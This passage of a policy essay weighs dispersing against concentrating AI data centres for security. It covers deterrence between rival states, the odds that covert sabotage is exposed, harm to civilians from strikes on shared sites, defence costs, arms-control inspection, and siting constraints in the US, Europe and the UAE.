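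That could change if AI became essential to retaliation. If AI systems ran most of a country's cyber operations, for example, losing compute would leave it less able to retaliate, which would make a surprise attack more attractive. A surprise attack would also be more attractive if only one of the two countries had dispersed its compute, because that country could attack first and expect to lose little when the other responded.

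Fear could also grow as one country approached superintelligence. Arnold describes a "preemptive spiral" in which each side expects the other to attack a project that is close to success, and so decides to attack first. Destroying the follower's data centres would not protect the leader's project, because the follower would attack with missiles or hackers. The leader would have to disable those forces, which would mean a much larger war. On this point the arms-control argument favours dispersal, because a leader whose compute could survive an attack would have less reason to attack first.

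The incentive to attack a site also depends on how much of the country's compute it holds. The largest American campus holds about 5%, so destroying it would achieve far less than using one warhead to destroy ten. A single national compound would be a much more tempting target. A giant campus in China might be too, because China has much less compute in total.

### The odds of staying hidden

Dispersal also makes secrecy harder for the attacker. If each covert act has a chance *p* of being traced, and the acts are independent, the chance that investigators trace at least one of *n* acts is

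1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a 10% risk per act, ten acts have a 65% chance of exposure.

| Covert acts | 2% risk per act | 10% risk per act | 25% risk per act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 27% | 58% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 76% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 94% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% | 99.7% |

By the earlier estimates, if new chips kept arriving, the United States would have to lose about a fifth of its compute to fall a month behind. The five largest sites hold about 17% of the national total, so an attacker would have to disable perhaps seven sites. If each attempt carried a 10% risk of exposure, the overall risk would be 52%. If only half of the attempts succeeded, the attacker would need about 14, and the overall risk would rise to 77%. If the same fifth of American compute stood on one campus, one successful attempt would be enough, and the risk of exposure would be 10%.

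Real acts would not be independent, because every other site would be on guard after the first and later acts would be riskier. If the risk of exposure started at 10% and rose by five percentage points with each act, the chance of exposure over ten acts would be 98%. But sites that depend on the same software can fail together, as Amazon's did in October 2025. A single act might then affect several sites, and spreading the buildings out would add less to the attacker's risk than the table suggests.

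Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on identifying the saboteur, because the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project even if no one knows who would carry out the sabotage. That is reasonable from the threatened country's point of view, but the saboteur still has to decide whether to act, and will worry more about being identified if it expects reprisals.

The arithmetic applies only to secret acts, since nobody could hide a missile strike for long. An attacker that finds secret sabotage too risky could give up or attack openly. Hendrycks and colleagues rank hostile acts by severity in an "escalation ladder" that starts with spying and ends with a large attack on many data centres, at which point the conflict becomes a wider war. Dispersal therefore makes a small, deniable attack less useful, but an attacker determined to cause a long delay would have to consider a far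 more dangerous one.

### Civilians in the way

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, often called Russia's Google, after Russia had struck data centres in Ukraine. At least two of the sites handled both AI work and everyday cloud services. People across Russia immediately had trouble sending emails, making payments and navigating, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. But the strikes made almost no difference to the global AI race, because Russia is years behind the leaders.

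A country that spread frontier AI work across a national cloud would put much more of it in buildings like these. The same chips might train a model one week and serve a hospital the next. Governments depend on such buildings too. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the American public sector, meaning the AI's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security.

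Running AI and civilian work in the same data centres might discourage some attackers. The laws of war forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and a government that wanted to slow a rival's AI without a war would not want to shut down the rival's banks. But Iran and Ukraine both struck data centres that civilians relied on, so civilian use offers little protection once a war has begun. Using civilian work to shield an AI programme would also put the state's own people at risk.

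If attacked, the victim would find it harder to treat the attack as a limited dispute over AI, because voters who could not buy food or reach a doctor would demand a response. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid this by building data centers in remote places and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services. Arnold doubts that the United States or China would make that distinction accurately and in time. That doubt would be more justified the more thoroughly a country mixed the two kinds of work.

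### Guarding and counting many sites

Stein (2026) argues in *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure* that cheap drones have turned concentrated infrastructure from a cost advantage into a security risk. Mehdi Paryavi, who founded a data centre think tank and advises the United Nations, however, favours concentration for Europe. In an interview summarised by Kitson (2026) in *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets*, Paryavi calls for a few heavily secured zones shared by European countries, possibly with bunkers and missile defences. Paryavi thinks remote locations no longer offer enough protection, and that energy and skilled workers are too scarce for scattered sites. Paryavi accepts that such protection would probably slow the growth of AI.

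Which of them is right depends on how good the defences are and how often the attacker tries. Suppose one zone holds all of a country's compute, and any attack that gets through destroys it. If the defences stop 80% of attacks, a single attack destroys 20% of the compute on average. With the same compute spread equally over ten undefended sites, a single attack destroys 10%. Against one attack, the zone therefore does better only if its defences stop more than 90% of attacks, or more than 1 − 1/*n* when the alternative is *n* equal, undefended sites. Ten attacks would destroy all ten undefended sites, whereas the zone would have an 11% chance of surviving them, so neither arrangement protects compute well against repeated attacks.

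Missile defences would be too expensive to install at every site. The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs to spend at least $2 billion more on physical and cyber defences for data centres by 2030. Divided among as many sites as Epoch AI's database contains, that would be about $20 million each, which might pay for guards, fences and network security, but not for missile defences. Operators also have little experience with missile threats. Ginger Matchett of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Egypt Independent that data centre protection had so far focused mainly on cyberattacks.

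Dispersal would also make an arms-control agreement harder to verify. Even now, roughly half of the world's AI compute is at sites missing from Epoch AI's database. Suppose a country has 100 sites and runs a forbidden project at five of them. Inspectors who visit ten sites a year, chosen at random, have a 42% chance of visiting at least one of the five in a given year. If the country had only ten sites, the inspectors would visit all of them.

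Inspectors might instead track chips. Hendrycks and Khoja mention technology to verify their location, which would work for a small site as well as for a campus. But inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. For this, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would examine a developer's code on site and, to protect its secrets, report only whether it was breaking the rules. They expect such tools to help in the far future, when AI development may need fewer or less centralised computers. Arnold objects that a country could reach dangerous capabilities before the tools exist. The technology for dispersing training is already more advanced than the technology for inspecting training.

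### What decides where data centres go

Limited electricity is the biggest constraint on building data centres in the United States, according to the American Security Project. By one estimate it cites, 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, though that may include projects that were little more than announcements. In December 2025, the operator of the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, including Virginia, failed for the first time to secure enough future power, falling about 6.6 gigawatts short of the reserve it needed. Texas is the only major data centre cluster where forecasters expect enough electricity through 2030, so developers have a strong reason to build there, even if doing so makes American compute more concentrated.

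Permits matter almost as much. State commissions approve much of the local grid, local authorities control land use, and federal law can't override either. Security is a newer concern. *Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes foreign adversaries as a threat on top of the more familiar problems of permits, power and water. Developers already accept other physical risks for a good location. The American Security Project reports that 79% of the data centre markets followed by the analytics firm First Street face serious hazards such as floods, extreme wind and wildfire.

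Dispersal would protect a country best if it kept some sites as spares. The American Security Project recommends building more data centres so that important work can move elsewhere if one fails, but only about 1% of American data centre capacity is vacant. A government that wanted more spare capacity would probably have to pay for it, since companies have little reason to leave profitable sites idle in case of war.

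American policy in 2026 has aimed mainly at building faster. In April, President Trump issued two formal decisions under the Defense Production Act, one on grid equipment and one on large-scale energy projects (Sofi, 2026, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*). More power would make it easier to build in more places, but it would also allow larger campuses. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence work. By June 2026 the government had still not produced the standards for them, according to the American Security Project.

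The US government also has no agency in charge of protecting AI data centres as a group. They are not among its 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each of which has a responsible agency. The American Security Project wants them to become the seventeenth. Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) covers a similar proposal made in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which would put the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in charge. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the group is also concerned that so many frontier AI companies and so much of their compute are in the United States. Designation would give companies access to federal help and could lead to common security standards, but it would not affect where they build.

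Europe is at an earlier stage and could still choose its sites with security in mind. The European Commission has invited bids for several AI "gigafactories", which could each cost $25 billion and take years to build. Kitson reports that the Commission has not said whether the risk of war will affect the plans. Paryavi thinks Europe should build more slowly because of that risk.

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest towards changing its plans because of attacks. The Straits Times reports that officials began to review their AI building plans soon after Iran started firing on the Gulf states in 2026. They intend to spread later data centres across the country and add air defences. They may also use blast-resistant concrete and put the facilities with the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first 200 megawatts should still open this year. G42, the company in charge, said work was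 going to plan and that it continually reviews the details.

The attacks do not seem to have reduced the region's ambitions. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* reports that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar still plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity between them, and argues that the reasons for building there have not changed. The UAE has a simpler choice between exposure and protection than the United States or China would. Mutual vulnerability gains the UAE nothing, because Iran has no frontier AI programme that the UAE could threaten in return.
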